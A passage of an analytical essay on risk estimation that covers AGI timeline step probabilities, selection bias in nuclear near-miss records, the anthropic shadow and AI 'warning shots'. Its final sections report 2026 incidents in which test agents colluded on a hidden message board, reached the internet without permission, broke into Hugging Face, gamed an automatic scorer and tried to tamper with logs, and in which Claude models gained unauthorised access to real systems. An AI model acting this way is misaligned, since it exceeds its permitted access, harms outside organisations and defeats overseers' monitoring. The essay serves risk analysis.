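They also say that the order matters more for their 2100 estimate. That is true in percentage points, since removing the same three risks would raise the estimate from 41% to 49%. But the relative increase is smaller, about a fifth compared with two-thirds for 2043.

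### What drives the result

The steps with low probabilities matter much more than the order. Here is the effect of changing one or more of the ten numbers and leaving the others alone:

| Change | Final result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40% |
| War, pandemics and depressions each at 95% | 0.57% |
| Chip and power production certain | 0.87% |
| Fast learning certain | 1.0% |
| All of the last five steps certain | 1.1% |
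| Low running costs certain | 2.5% |
| Fast learning and low running costs both certain | 6.2% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to try their own numbers, and warned that it is hard to get an estimate above 10%. One way to do so is to double the probabilities of the first five steps, capping each at 100%, and assume that neither people nor AI decide to slow down, which gives 14%.

They also explained that if some steps always succeed or fail together, one should keep the estimate for the least likely step and set the others to 100%. Among the first five steps, the least likely is the one on running costs, at 16%, so treating those five this way gives a final result of 6%. Treating all ten this way gives 16%.

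The lowest number in the table is the 16% for running costs. Even if none of the numbers were conditional, and each was the step's overall probability, the probability that all ten steps happen couldn't exceed that of the least likely step, 16%. A contest judge who put it at 45% must therefore disagree about running costs, however strongly the steps are correlated.

The estimate for running costs comes from comparing computers with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it 80% likely that the computation AGI needs would be within a factor of 10,000, in either direction, of their estimate for the brain. They judged 2023 hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expected it to improve by no more than about a factor of 100 within 15 years. Evidence that AI can do most jobs with far less computation than the brain uses would therefore undermine their result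 more than any error about war would.

Some of their other estimates can be checked against events. No war, pandemic or depression had derailed AI by October 2026. If these risks were spread evenly over the years to 2043, avoiding them for the first three years and a few months would raise the chance of avoiding all three from 60% to 65%. The final estimate would rise only to 0.44%, and the technical steps now have less time left.

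The evidence about production is stronger. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered it aggressive to assume that the data-centre revenue of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, would keep growing by 50% a year. That revenue has grown faster since 2023. But higher prices can also raise revenue, and sustaining such growth for 20 years is much harder than for three. Even if we treated production as certain, the result would be below 1%.

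The steps for learning and running costs are more important but harder to check, because they cover nearly all valuable work. If AI became quick to train and cheap to run for programming, that would be evidence for both steps, but it would not settle whether the same was possible for the work of nurses or electricians.

### Early arrival and higher risk

Soares expected humanity's odds to be better if AGI came after 2070. He wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that most of the survival probability in his three-premise estimate came from the possibility of having more time than he expected.

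Some of this follows directly from the deadline. His 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070 leaves a 23% chance of no catastrophe by then, and 15 of those 23 percentage points come from worlds where nobody can build APS systems by 2070. An estimate with a deadline counts those worlds as survivals, although AI could still destroy humanity in 2080.

A deadline can also make early arrival look more dangerous than it is. Suppose powerful AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year after it arrives. If it arrives in 2040, the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 is 45%. If it arrives in 2060, the chance is 18%, because the estimate covers only 10 years of risk instead of 30.

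Early arrival might also raise the risk causally, by giving people less time to prepare. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On these figures, the risk would be 29% in 2043 and 2% in 2070, so extra time alone could explain why Soares was more hopeful about late arrival. But McAleese called the estimates very uncertain, and the decline would be steady only if new researchers made up for the easiest problems running out.

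McAleese distinguishes step risks, which come from a single event such as the creation of superintelligence, from state risks, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable. Delaying superintelligence by a year might reduce the step risk but adds another year of state risk. Natural disasters add very little, about 1 in 10,000 per century. He is more concerned about engineered pathogens and other new technologies, which a well-aligned superintelligence might protect people from.

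The other possible reason is selection. AGI is more likely to arrive early in worlds where developers race and governments don't regulate them, and these worlds might be dangerous no matter when it arrived. The table below divides 100 hypothetical worlds equally between racing and cautious ones. In both types, late arrival lowers the risk by ten percentage points.

| Type of world | AGI arrives early | Risk if early | AGI arrives late | Risk if late |
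|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 30 worlds | 40% | 20 worlds | 30% |
| Cautious | 10 worlds | 20% | 40 worlds | 10% |

The average risk is 35% in the 40 worlds where AGI arrives early and 17% in the 60 where it arrives late. If an outside event, such as a shortage of chips, delayed AGI in the 40 early worlds and changed nothing else, their risk would fall to 25%. The other eight percentage points of the gap exist because three-quarters of the early worlds are racing, compared with a third of the late ones. Comparing the two averages therefore overstates how much delay would reduce the risk.

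The effect of a delay on risk therefore depends on how people bring it about. A treaty that slowed AI by ending the race would turn racing worlds into cautious ones and could lower the risk by more than ten points. A country that sabotaged its rival's data centres might delay AI but make the race fiercer.

Selection could also make early arrival safer. If AGI comes soon, developers will probably have built it with methods much like today's, so existing safety research is more likely to apply to it. McAleese points out that alignment researchers risk studying the wrong kind of system when AGI is far off. If AGI arrives late because current methods failed and unfamiliar ones replaced them, some of the extra years of research may have been wasted.

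Published forecasts rarely separate these effects. McAleese cites two surveys of experts. In one, the median date for AI that could do most human jobs was 2040, and the average chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe was 18%. In the other, the median date was 2066 and the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The group that expected AI sooner was more worried, but the surveys defined the danger and summarised the answers differently. The figures also don't show how any one expert thought the risk depended on the date.

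A survey could ask each forecaster for the risk if AGI arrives before 2043, the risk if it arrives after 2070, and how the first number would change if an accident at a chip factory delayed AGI by ten years. The difference between the first two answers would reflect both time to prepare and selection, while the third answer would come much closer to the effect of time alone.

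## What near-misses show about links between safeguards

A near-miss is an event in which some safeguards failed and a later one, or chance, prevented the disaster. When a disaster has never happened, near-misses may be the best evidence of how its safeguards perform under strain and whether they tend to fail together. But any record of near-misses is a selected sample. It excludes events in which nothing prevented the disaster, as well as near-misses that went unnoticed or unreported. If the disaster could have killed the people who keep the record, the sample is also limited to events they survived.

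### A thousand failures of the first safeguard

Suppose a dangerous system has two safeguards, and disaster follows only if both fail. The first safeguard fails 1,000 times. Half of these failures happen under low stress, when the second safeguard fails 1% of the time, and half under high stress, when it fails 50% of the time.

| Conditions | First safeguard fails | Second also fails (disaster) | Second holds (near-miss) |
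|---|---|---|---|
| Low stress | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| High stress | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 255 | 745 |

The second safeguard fails in 25.5% of these cases. A researcher who has only the 745 near-misses can't find this rate by counting, because the second safeguard held in all of them. Suppose the researcher learns the 1% and 50% failure rates from tests and weights them by the mix of near-misses. Two-thirds of the near-misses happened under low stress, so the average is 0.664 × 1% + 0.336 × 50%, or 17.4%.

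This makes the safeguards look more independent than they are. Suppose the first safeguard has the same failure rates as the second, 1% under low stress and 50% under high stress. Its 1,000 failures then come from 50,000 low-stress operations and 1,000 high-stress ones, and each safeguard fails in about 2% of all 51,000 operations. If the two were independent, the second would fail in about 20 of the 1,000 cases. It fails in 255, because high stress makes both safeguards more likely to fail. The researcher would expect 174, and so would notice the link but underestimate it.

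The size of the error depends on how much the second safeguard's failure rate varies. If m is its average failure rate over all 1,000 cases and v is the variance of that rate, the estimate from near-misses is

m − v / (1 − m)

Here v is 0.245², or 0.060, which gives 0.255 − 0.060/0.745 = 0.174. If the second safeguard failed equally often in all conditions, v would be zero and the estimate from near-misses would be correct.

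A researcher who knows the failure rates can correct for the selection by dividing the number of near-misses in each group by that group's chance of avoiding disaster. This gives 495/0.99 = 500 low-stress cases and 250/0.5 = 500 high-stress cases. But the correction requires the 50% failure rate, which can't be estimated from the near-misses. More dangerous conditions also produce fewer near-misses. For example, if the second safeguard failed 90% of the time under high stress, only 50 of the 500 high-stress cases would be near-misses.

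In some industries, researchers can look up the disasters separately, but in others they have to estimate the last steps from related cases. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the supersonic airliner Concorde as an example. Concorde had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank. The fuel caught fire and the plane crashed.

Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. No leak had yet led to a fatal crash, but Hellman argues that engineers could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the chance that a leak would cause a fire and that a fire would cause a crash. He suggests estimating the risk of nuclear war in the same way, using war games that ended badly and wars that broke out despite attempts at deterrence.

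### Which near-misses people report

Uneven reporting can make the error larger or reverse it. Suppose people report 40% of the low-stress near-misses but only 10% of the high-stress ones, perhaps because the high-stress ones are more embarrassing or involve military secrets. The researcher then has 198 low-stress cases and 25 high-stress ones, and the estimate falls from 17.4% to 6.5%. If the reporting rates are swapped, because frightening events are more memorable, the estimate is 34%, which is too high.

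Secrecy has kept some of the most serious nuclear cases out of the record for decades, so a count of close calls can miss them. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Hellman reports that a crew member said the captain had ordered his men to arm the torpedo, and that this account became known only in 2002. Americans learned only in 1992 that the Soviet Union had also put battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to repel an invasion.

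The political scientist Scott Sagan searched declassified American archives for near-misses. *The limits of safety* describes nuclear-armed bombers that got lost and flew into the Soviet warning system, and Air Force officers who tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders.

Other countries have released less. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the United Nations disarmament research institute, reproduces a list by the think tank Chatham House of 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. Six involved the Soviet Union or Russia, four involved the United States, and none involved France or China.

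Those two countries may have had fewer close calls, partly because they had fewer weapons, or they may have kept their close calls secret. France's absence from the list is poor evidence that its leaders understood the danger. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) used sources that earlier researchers had not examined to study how the French interpreted the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that some causes of overconfidence about controlling nuclear crises are particularly acute in France.

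Uneven reporting can also make safeguards seem to share a common cause of failure. Four of the 13 incidents on the Chatham House list happened in October and November 1962. The Cuban missile crisis probably weakened several safeguards at once, but historians have also studied it unusually closely, so they may have found a larger share of its close calls than of those in quieter years.

### How nuclear safeguards fail together

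In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety* (1995), Sagan warned that extra safety devices often introduce hidden common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards. Suppose two alarms each fail independently 1% of the time, so both fail one time in 10,000. If they also share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, both will fail about 11 times in 10,000. Adding a third such alarm on the same supply only lowers the chance of all three failing to about 10 in 10,000.

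Adding safeguards can reduce safety. Sagan called this the "problem of redundancy problem" in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, explaining that every added precaution makes a system more complex. According to a comparison of theories from his book, reprinted by Borrie, backups also encourage people to take risks. For example, an operator who trusts the second alarm may be slower to repair the first.

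A military alert can be a common cause too. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the American pilot Chuck Maultsby got lost over the Arctic in a U-2 spy plane and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off to protect him. Because of the alert, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of their usual conventional ones. Sagan, quoted by Hellman, says the only remaining control on those weapons was the individual pilots' discipline.

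Maultsby left Soviet airspace before the fighters met. The alert had weakened safeguards on both sides. If he had made the same mistake on an ordinary day, the American fighters would have carried conventional missiles, and Soviet commanders would have had less reason to see a stray plane as the start of an attack.

The submarine incident happened on the same day. The crew member said the captain was under severe physical and mental pressure, took the practice depth charges for real ones, and thought a world war might already have started. Another officer talked the captain out of using the torpedo.

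The captain's judgement was one of the safeguards against unauthorised use, and the crisis had impaired it. The other officer faced the same pressure and still judged correctly. Whether a crisis ends as a near-miss depends on both the conditions and how people handle them, so near-misses under high stress will tend to involve unusually level-headed people. Someone who studies only these cases may conclude that officers usually stay calm.

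Some safeguards don't become less reliable in a crisis. On 3 June 1980 a computer chip failed at the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and its screens falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Chips can fail in quiet months as well as tense ones. Tension might make operators more likely to believe a false warning, but if it doesn't also affect the chips, it doesn't make the two failures correlated.

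Near-misses can also expose a link nobody suspected. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber dropped two nuclear bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began its detonation process, and according to Borrie, a single low-voltage switch stopped it after all its other safety systems had failed.

Engineers could learn a lot from such an accident. Suppose a bomb has four safeguards and explodes if they all fail in a crash. Its designers are 99% sure that each safeguard fails independently in 1% of crashes. They give a 1% chance to a design flaw that makes each one fail in half of crashes, still independently. In the first crash, three safeguards fail and the fourth holds. The probability of this is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, with the flaw and about one in a million without it. The designers should now be more than 99% sure that the flaw exists, and their estimate of the chance that the next crash will cause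 an explosion should rise from about 0.06% to about 6%.

It is slightly reassuring that the fourth safeguard held, but the failure of the other three matters much more. An engineer who recorded only that the bomb didn't explode would miss almost all of this evidence. Hellman makes the same point by comparing each year without nuclear war to a coin that lands on tails. If the coin teeters on its edge before falling, heads was more likely than we would estimate by only counting tails.

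### Why 13 close calls did not end in war

Hellman thinks it is reasonable to put the probability that the submarine's crew would have used the torpedo at about 25%, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. If each of the 13 incidents on the Chatham House list had a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war, and they were independent, the chance of getting through them all without a war would be 0.75¹³, or 2.4%. Anyone who assigns such probabilities to many close calls has to explain why no war happened.

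One explanation is that the probabilities are too high. People who lived through the Cuban crisis disagreed widely about the danger. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, while Kennedy himself put the odds of war between one in three and even. Hellman's 25% is also a rough figure based on the views of two people, and it is the chance that one torpedo would be used, which might not have led to a nuclear war. If using the torpedo had a 50% chance of leading to war, the chance of war from that incident would be 12.5%. If the same 12.5% applied to each of the 13 incidents, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be 18%.

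Luck is another possible explanation, and if luck prevented a war, the safeguards deserve less credit. Milan's blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's verdict that the American armed forces had less success than people knew at the time, but "more success than we should have reasonably expected". Pelopidas argues that scholars should take luck seriously as an explanation.

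The close calls may also depend on one another. Suppose that in half of all worlds the leaders of the nuclear powers are reckless and each close call has a 45% chance of ending in war, while in the other half they are cautious and the chance is 5%. The first close call still has a 25% chance of ending in war, but the chance of getting through all 13 is now about 26%, almost all of it from the cautious worlds.

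In this model, the right probability is 25% for the first close call but about 5% for the thirteenth, because after 12 peaceful outcomes the leaders are almost certainly cautious. Someone who uses 25% every time makes the same mistake as Silver did with Trump's six stages.

A 5% risk per close call is still dangerous. Another 13 close calls would have a 49% chance of causing a war, even with the same cautious leaders, and new leaders might not be cautious. So past peaceful outcomes can be good evidence that the early estimates were too high, but people could still be overconfident, as Pelopidas worries.

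Hellman uses both survival and near-misses to estimate the risk of a major nuclear war. He counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence, starting in 1955. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be only 0.1%, so he treats 10% as an upper limit. The chance would be 52% at a risk of 1% a year and 94% at 0.1% a year, so survival alone does little to distinguish between those two risks.

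Hellman relies on the Cuban Missile Crisis to rule out a risk of 0.1% a year. One major crisis in 66 years suggests about 15 in 1,000 years, and he thinks at least one of the 15 would probably lead to nuclear war. That is true if each crisis has at least a 4.5% chance of leading to war. If the chance is 1 in 100, as Bundy estimated, the chance of war from all 15 is only 14%. Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year therefore depends heavily on how dangerous he thinks one near-miss was.

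### The anthropic shadow

A more radical explanation for the lack of a nuclear war is a selection effect. If a war would have killed the people who now study the Cold War, they were bound to find that there had been no war, however likely one was. Some people conclude that they can learn nothing about the risk from their own survival.

This extends an argument that *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes mainly about natural disasters. In its example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Humans are alive at the end in 55% of worlds, the 50% with no eruption and the 5% where they survived one. Only one in 11 of these worlds has had an eruption, so the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency among worlds with survivors.

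"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the disasters that people could not find in their past because nobody would have survived them. It concludes that historical records lead people to underestimate the most destructive risks, and that they should have no confidence in an estimate based on history for an event that would certainly have killed everyone.

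Even by their formula, the effect is small when people usually survive. If humans had a 90% chance of surviving an eruption, the factor would fall from 5.5 to 1.06. The shadow could distort the record of nuclear wars only to the extent that a war would have left nobody to study it.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He agrees that if the eruption rate is already known, survivors should expect to find fewer eruptions in their past than that rate suggests. But real survivors don't know the rate, and their survival is evidence that it is low. He argues that the two effects cancel out.

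We can check this by comparing two possible rates, a 1 in 11 chance of an eruption per million years and a 1 in 2 chance. Suppose people look back over 11 million years and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. As before, an eruption kills everyone 90% of the time. This is how likely each piece of evidence is:

| Evidence | If the rate is 1 in 11 | If the rate is 1 in 2 | Which rate it favours |
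|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The argument for an anthropic shadow uses only the second row, where finding just one eruption is evidence for the higher rate. But the survivors also have the evidence in the first row, which is much stronger. Combining the two rows gives the same 72 to 1 as counting one eruption in 11 periods and ignoring whether it could have killed anyone.

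People who know how many eruptions there were learn nothing more about the eruption rate from their own survival, because the chance that none of k eruptions was fatal is 0.1^k whatever the rate.

Thomas also imagines a Martian whose life never depended on Earth's volcanoes. If the Martian studies the same geological record as a human, she has the same relevant evidence, so Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions. He acknowledges that his argument makes a controversial assumption, namely that people should match their confidence to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist.

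A calculation about the Cold War gives a similar result. Suppose the Cold War was equally likely to have been very dangerous, with a 99% chance of causing human extinction, or less dangerous, with a 10% chance. People survive in 1% of the very dangerous worlds and 90% of the less dangerous ones. Someone alive afterwards should therefore lower the probability that it was very dangerous from 50% to 1/91, or about 1.1%.

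If the surviving worlds have equal populations, the answer is the same whether or not worlds with more people get extra weight, because the extra weight cancels out. Theories of how to reason from one's own existence differ on whether to give that weight.

The 1.1% is so low mainly because the example compares two extreme risks. If a very dangerous Cold War had a 50% chance of causing extinction instead of 99%, survival would lower the probability that the Cold War was very dangerous only from 50% to 36%. Survival is much stronger evidence against a 99% risk of extinction than against a 50% risk.

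### Sampling survivors and following one history

Thomas's argument doesn't correct the error in the first example, where the near-misses suggested a failure rate of 17.4% instead of 25.5%. He explains the relevant distinction with two ways of studying a diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their never having had a fatal heart attack is little evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. But if the researcher chose ten young people on the diet at random and all of them lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

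The researcher saw the 745 near-misses but not the 255 disasters, and the near-misses would have been in the file however many disasters there were. Like the centenarians whom the researcher sought out, the near-misses are a sample of only the surviving cases. The researcher should correct for this by giving more weight to the high-stress near-misses.

The history of nuclear weapons since 1955 is more like a study that follows people from youth. There has been no nuclear war, so no failures of the first safeguard are missing from the record of near-misses because they led to war. Suppose there have been 12 such failures, all known to historians, with eight under low stress and four under high stress. If the second safeguard fails 1% of the time under low stress and 50% under high stress, the chance of avoiding war in these 12 cases was 0.99⁸ × 0.5⁴, or about 6%. That chance doesn't depend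 on how common high stress generally is, so it is no reason to think that high-stress failures are more common than the four in 12 that historians observed.

A historian should therefore use that mix as it stands, which gives an average failure rate of 17% for the second safeguard. The historian should not give the four high-stress cases more weight, although the researcher with the file of 745 should. The safeguard held all four times under high stress, so if anything, 50% may be too high.

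Nuclear historians still don't know about every close call. If governments have hidden the most stressful ones, the historian's 17% is too low, and everyone's survival doesn't correct it. Each newly declassified incident could then raise the estimate of how often stress weakens the safeguards, and would add another case in which the last safeguard, or luck, prevented a war.

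## AI incidents and warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful but limited AI failure that could prompt people to be more careful, which can lower the risk of catastrophe. It can also be a bad sign, because warning shots are more common in worlds where AI is hard to control or where people have ignored earlier warnings.

### How people might correct course

Carlsmith expected most warning shots to come from fairly weak AI systems, which are easier to stop and worse at predicting what people will notice. His 2021 examples included systems that lie to people, break out of contained environments or access resources without permission.

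He thought a serious failure could lead developers to adopt stricter safety standards, in addition to prompting the product recalls, new laws and international bans mentioned earlier. There are precedents for such restraint. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and people have avoided human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons.

Carlsmith found it too optimistic to conclude, as some people do, that if AI improves gradually, warning shots will give everyone enough time to fix the problem. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or can fix only its symptoms. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Warning shots may also become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will detect, even if the systems are no safer. Some developers may carry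 on despite the warnings because they think the risk is low or the profits are worth it.

Carlsmith compared AI risk with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledged that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which would make it harder to ignore.

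### Two kinds of society

Carlsmith's fourth premise, as noted earlier, requires people to have responded badly to warnings. An invented example shows how this changes the mix of worlds. Suppose 60% of societies respond to warnings and 40% do not. Without a warning, each has a 20% chance of catastrophe. A warning cuts this to 2% in a responsive society and changes nothing in an unresponsive one. After the warning, a second serious incident follows in 10% of responsive societies and 80% of unresponsive ones. This is what happens to 1,000 societies:

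| | Responsive | Unresponsive | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All societies, with no warning | 600 | 400 | 20% |
| All societies, after one warning | 600 | 400 | 9.2% |
| Those with a second incident | 60 | 320 | 17.2% |
| Those without a second incident | 540 | 80 | 4.3% |

The first warning more than halves the average risk. The second incident raises the estimate from 9.2% to 17.2% because a society that has a second incident is probably unresponsive, not because the incident makes a catastrophe more likely in any society. Catastrophes also select for unresponsive societies. Of the 92 societies that have a catastrophe after one warning, 80 are unresponsive.

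A second incident could reduce risk and still be evidence that the risk is higher. Suppose it persuades a quarter of the unresponsive societies to start responding. Someone who sees a second incident should then put the risk at 13.4%, still higher than 9.2%. But staging a second incident in all 1,000 societies, as a demonstration, would lower the average risk to 7.4%.

The example assumes that the first warning is equally likely everywhere, but a warning may be evidence that AI is hard to control. Suppose AI is hard to control in half of all worlds, where the risk is 35%, and easy to control in the other half, where it is 5%. The average is still 20%. Suppose also that a first warning occurs in 80% of the hard worlds and 20% of the easy ones. Seeing one would then raise the estimate to 29% if no society responded. If 60% of societies respond and cut their risk by nine-tenths, the estimate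 falls to 13.3%. If only 20% respond, it is 23.8%, which is higher than before the warning, even though the warning made some societies safer and none more dangerous.

A quiet period after a warning is reassuring only if people would have noticed another incident. If unresponsive societies overlook half of their second incidents, a society that has not noticed a second incident faces a risk of 7.5% instead of 4.3%.

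### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents that worked through long tasks on their own, and left many of its usual safeguards off to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

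Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were trying to cheat on their tests, many of which may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a post of the same title that about 1,200 agents had used a message board, worked together for days to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. If agents learn to tamper with logs successfully, people may never see some future warning shots.

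Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The following day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face might have worked this out anyway, because OpenAI's systems had turned up in its own investigation.

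There had been earlier signs of trouble, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's technical report describes these:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
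| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using an internal service to communicate and to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of that service, which had stopped working | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it |

The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to reach the internet and had set up a new message board. The repair had blocked the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents still tended to look for others.

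OpenAI resembles an unresponsive society here, but the people who saw the signs in May did not run the response in July. The company may have been willing to respond but bad at passing warnings to people who could act. Better reporting rules could fix that fairly quickly, whereas a company that understood the danger and carried on anyway would need different leaders or outside pressure.

Almost all the public evidence about May and June comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that begins after the last sign in the table.

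### What Anthropic and the UK institute found

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in total.

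Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment, the models did have access. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and later notified the organisations. The two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The earliest incident dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that this incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's reply to earlier questions suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

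Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the test asked under a false belief. But some of the models had evidence that their targets were real. The oldest of the three, Opus 4.7, recognised this and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity".

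The newest model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic said this fitted the idea that more advanced models behave better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. There is also a selection effect, because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model had already broken into a real system. A model that recognised the danger earlier and left the system alone would not appear among the incidents. To compare the models, Anthropic would need to know how often each one came across a real system and what it did next.

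On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so its actions cannot be explained by a mistaken belief that it was offline.

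The cluster of three disclosures within 15 days partly reflects where people looked, as does the cluster of close calls in October 1962. Anthropic's earliest incident was three months old, and Anthropic found it only because OpenAI's announcement had prompted a search. The timing of the disclosures therefore doesn't mean that AI suddenly became more dangerous in late July.

### Pauses and repairs

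Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever the models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, staff had let the test continue after confirming that the agents were misbehaving.

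Anthropic changed its rules on containment, monitoring and outside testers, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company also added a test that recreates the conditions of its own incidents, with a faulty environment and a task that has no legitimate solution.

The pauses are reassuring only to the extent that an unresponsive company would have been less likely to pause. In the two-society example, suppose responsive societies are twice as likely as unresponsive ones to pause after the first warning. Seeing a pause then raises the probability that a society is responsive from 60% to 75%, and the estimated risk falls from 9.2% to 6.5%. If bad publicity would have forced either kind of society to pause, the estimate should stay at 9.2%. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards partly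 because of the abilities of its next model, Astra, and not only in response to the breach.

### Does fixing one problem prevent the next?

One argument in online forum discussions about AI risk is that a record of repairs is a bad sign. If a team fixes problems A, B and C after they occur, it has failed three times to prevent a problem, so we should expect it to fail to prevent problem D as well. This matters most if D could be catastrophic, because the team might not get the chance to fix it.

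Suppose half of all teams are far-sighted and prevent 90% of problems, while the other half are reactive and prevent 30%. A team chosen at random has a 60% chance of preventing the next problem. If it has just let three problems through, the odds are 343 to 1 that it is reactive, and its chance of preventing the fourth is only about 30%. The estimate is lower because the three failures are evidence that the team is reactive, not because the repairs that followed them made the team worse.

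Each repair may also leave fewer problems to find, so the same record could mean that the team is getting safer, whether it is far-sighted or reactive. In the example, if a fourth problem is certain to arise, the chance that it gets past the team has risen from 40% to 70%. But if the first three repairs have cut the chance of a fourth problem arising to 50%, the chance of another failure is only 35%. The chance of another failure falls below the original 40% only if the repairs bring the chance of a fourth problem below about 57%.

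Whether they do depends on what the team repaired. OpenAI's work on 5 and 6 July blocked particular routes, and the agents found others almost immediately. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop when a task is impossible. This could prevent many kinds of failure at once if it works, but it could also teach the models to hide their cheating better, as Carlsmith feared with lying. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of AI misbehaviour to assess whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes.

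New models also bring new problems. Anthropic wrote in its later assessment that as models advance, it gets harder to monitor them and to stop them from exploiting flaws in how they earn rewards. A team could therefore fall behind even if it made good repairs every year.

### What the incidents say about links between steps

The incidents are evidence that safeguards can fail together. In all three cases, the testers had deliberately turned off the protections that normally stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning also didn't cover the tests. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it used hindsight to improve the monitors for its investigation, so if the current system includes those improvements, detecting the same incident is an easy test of that system.

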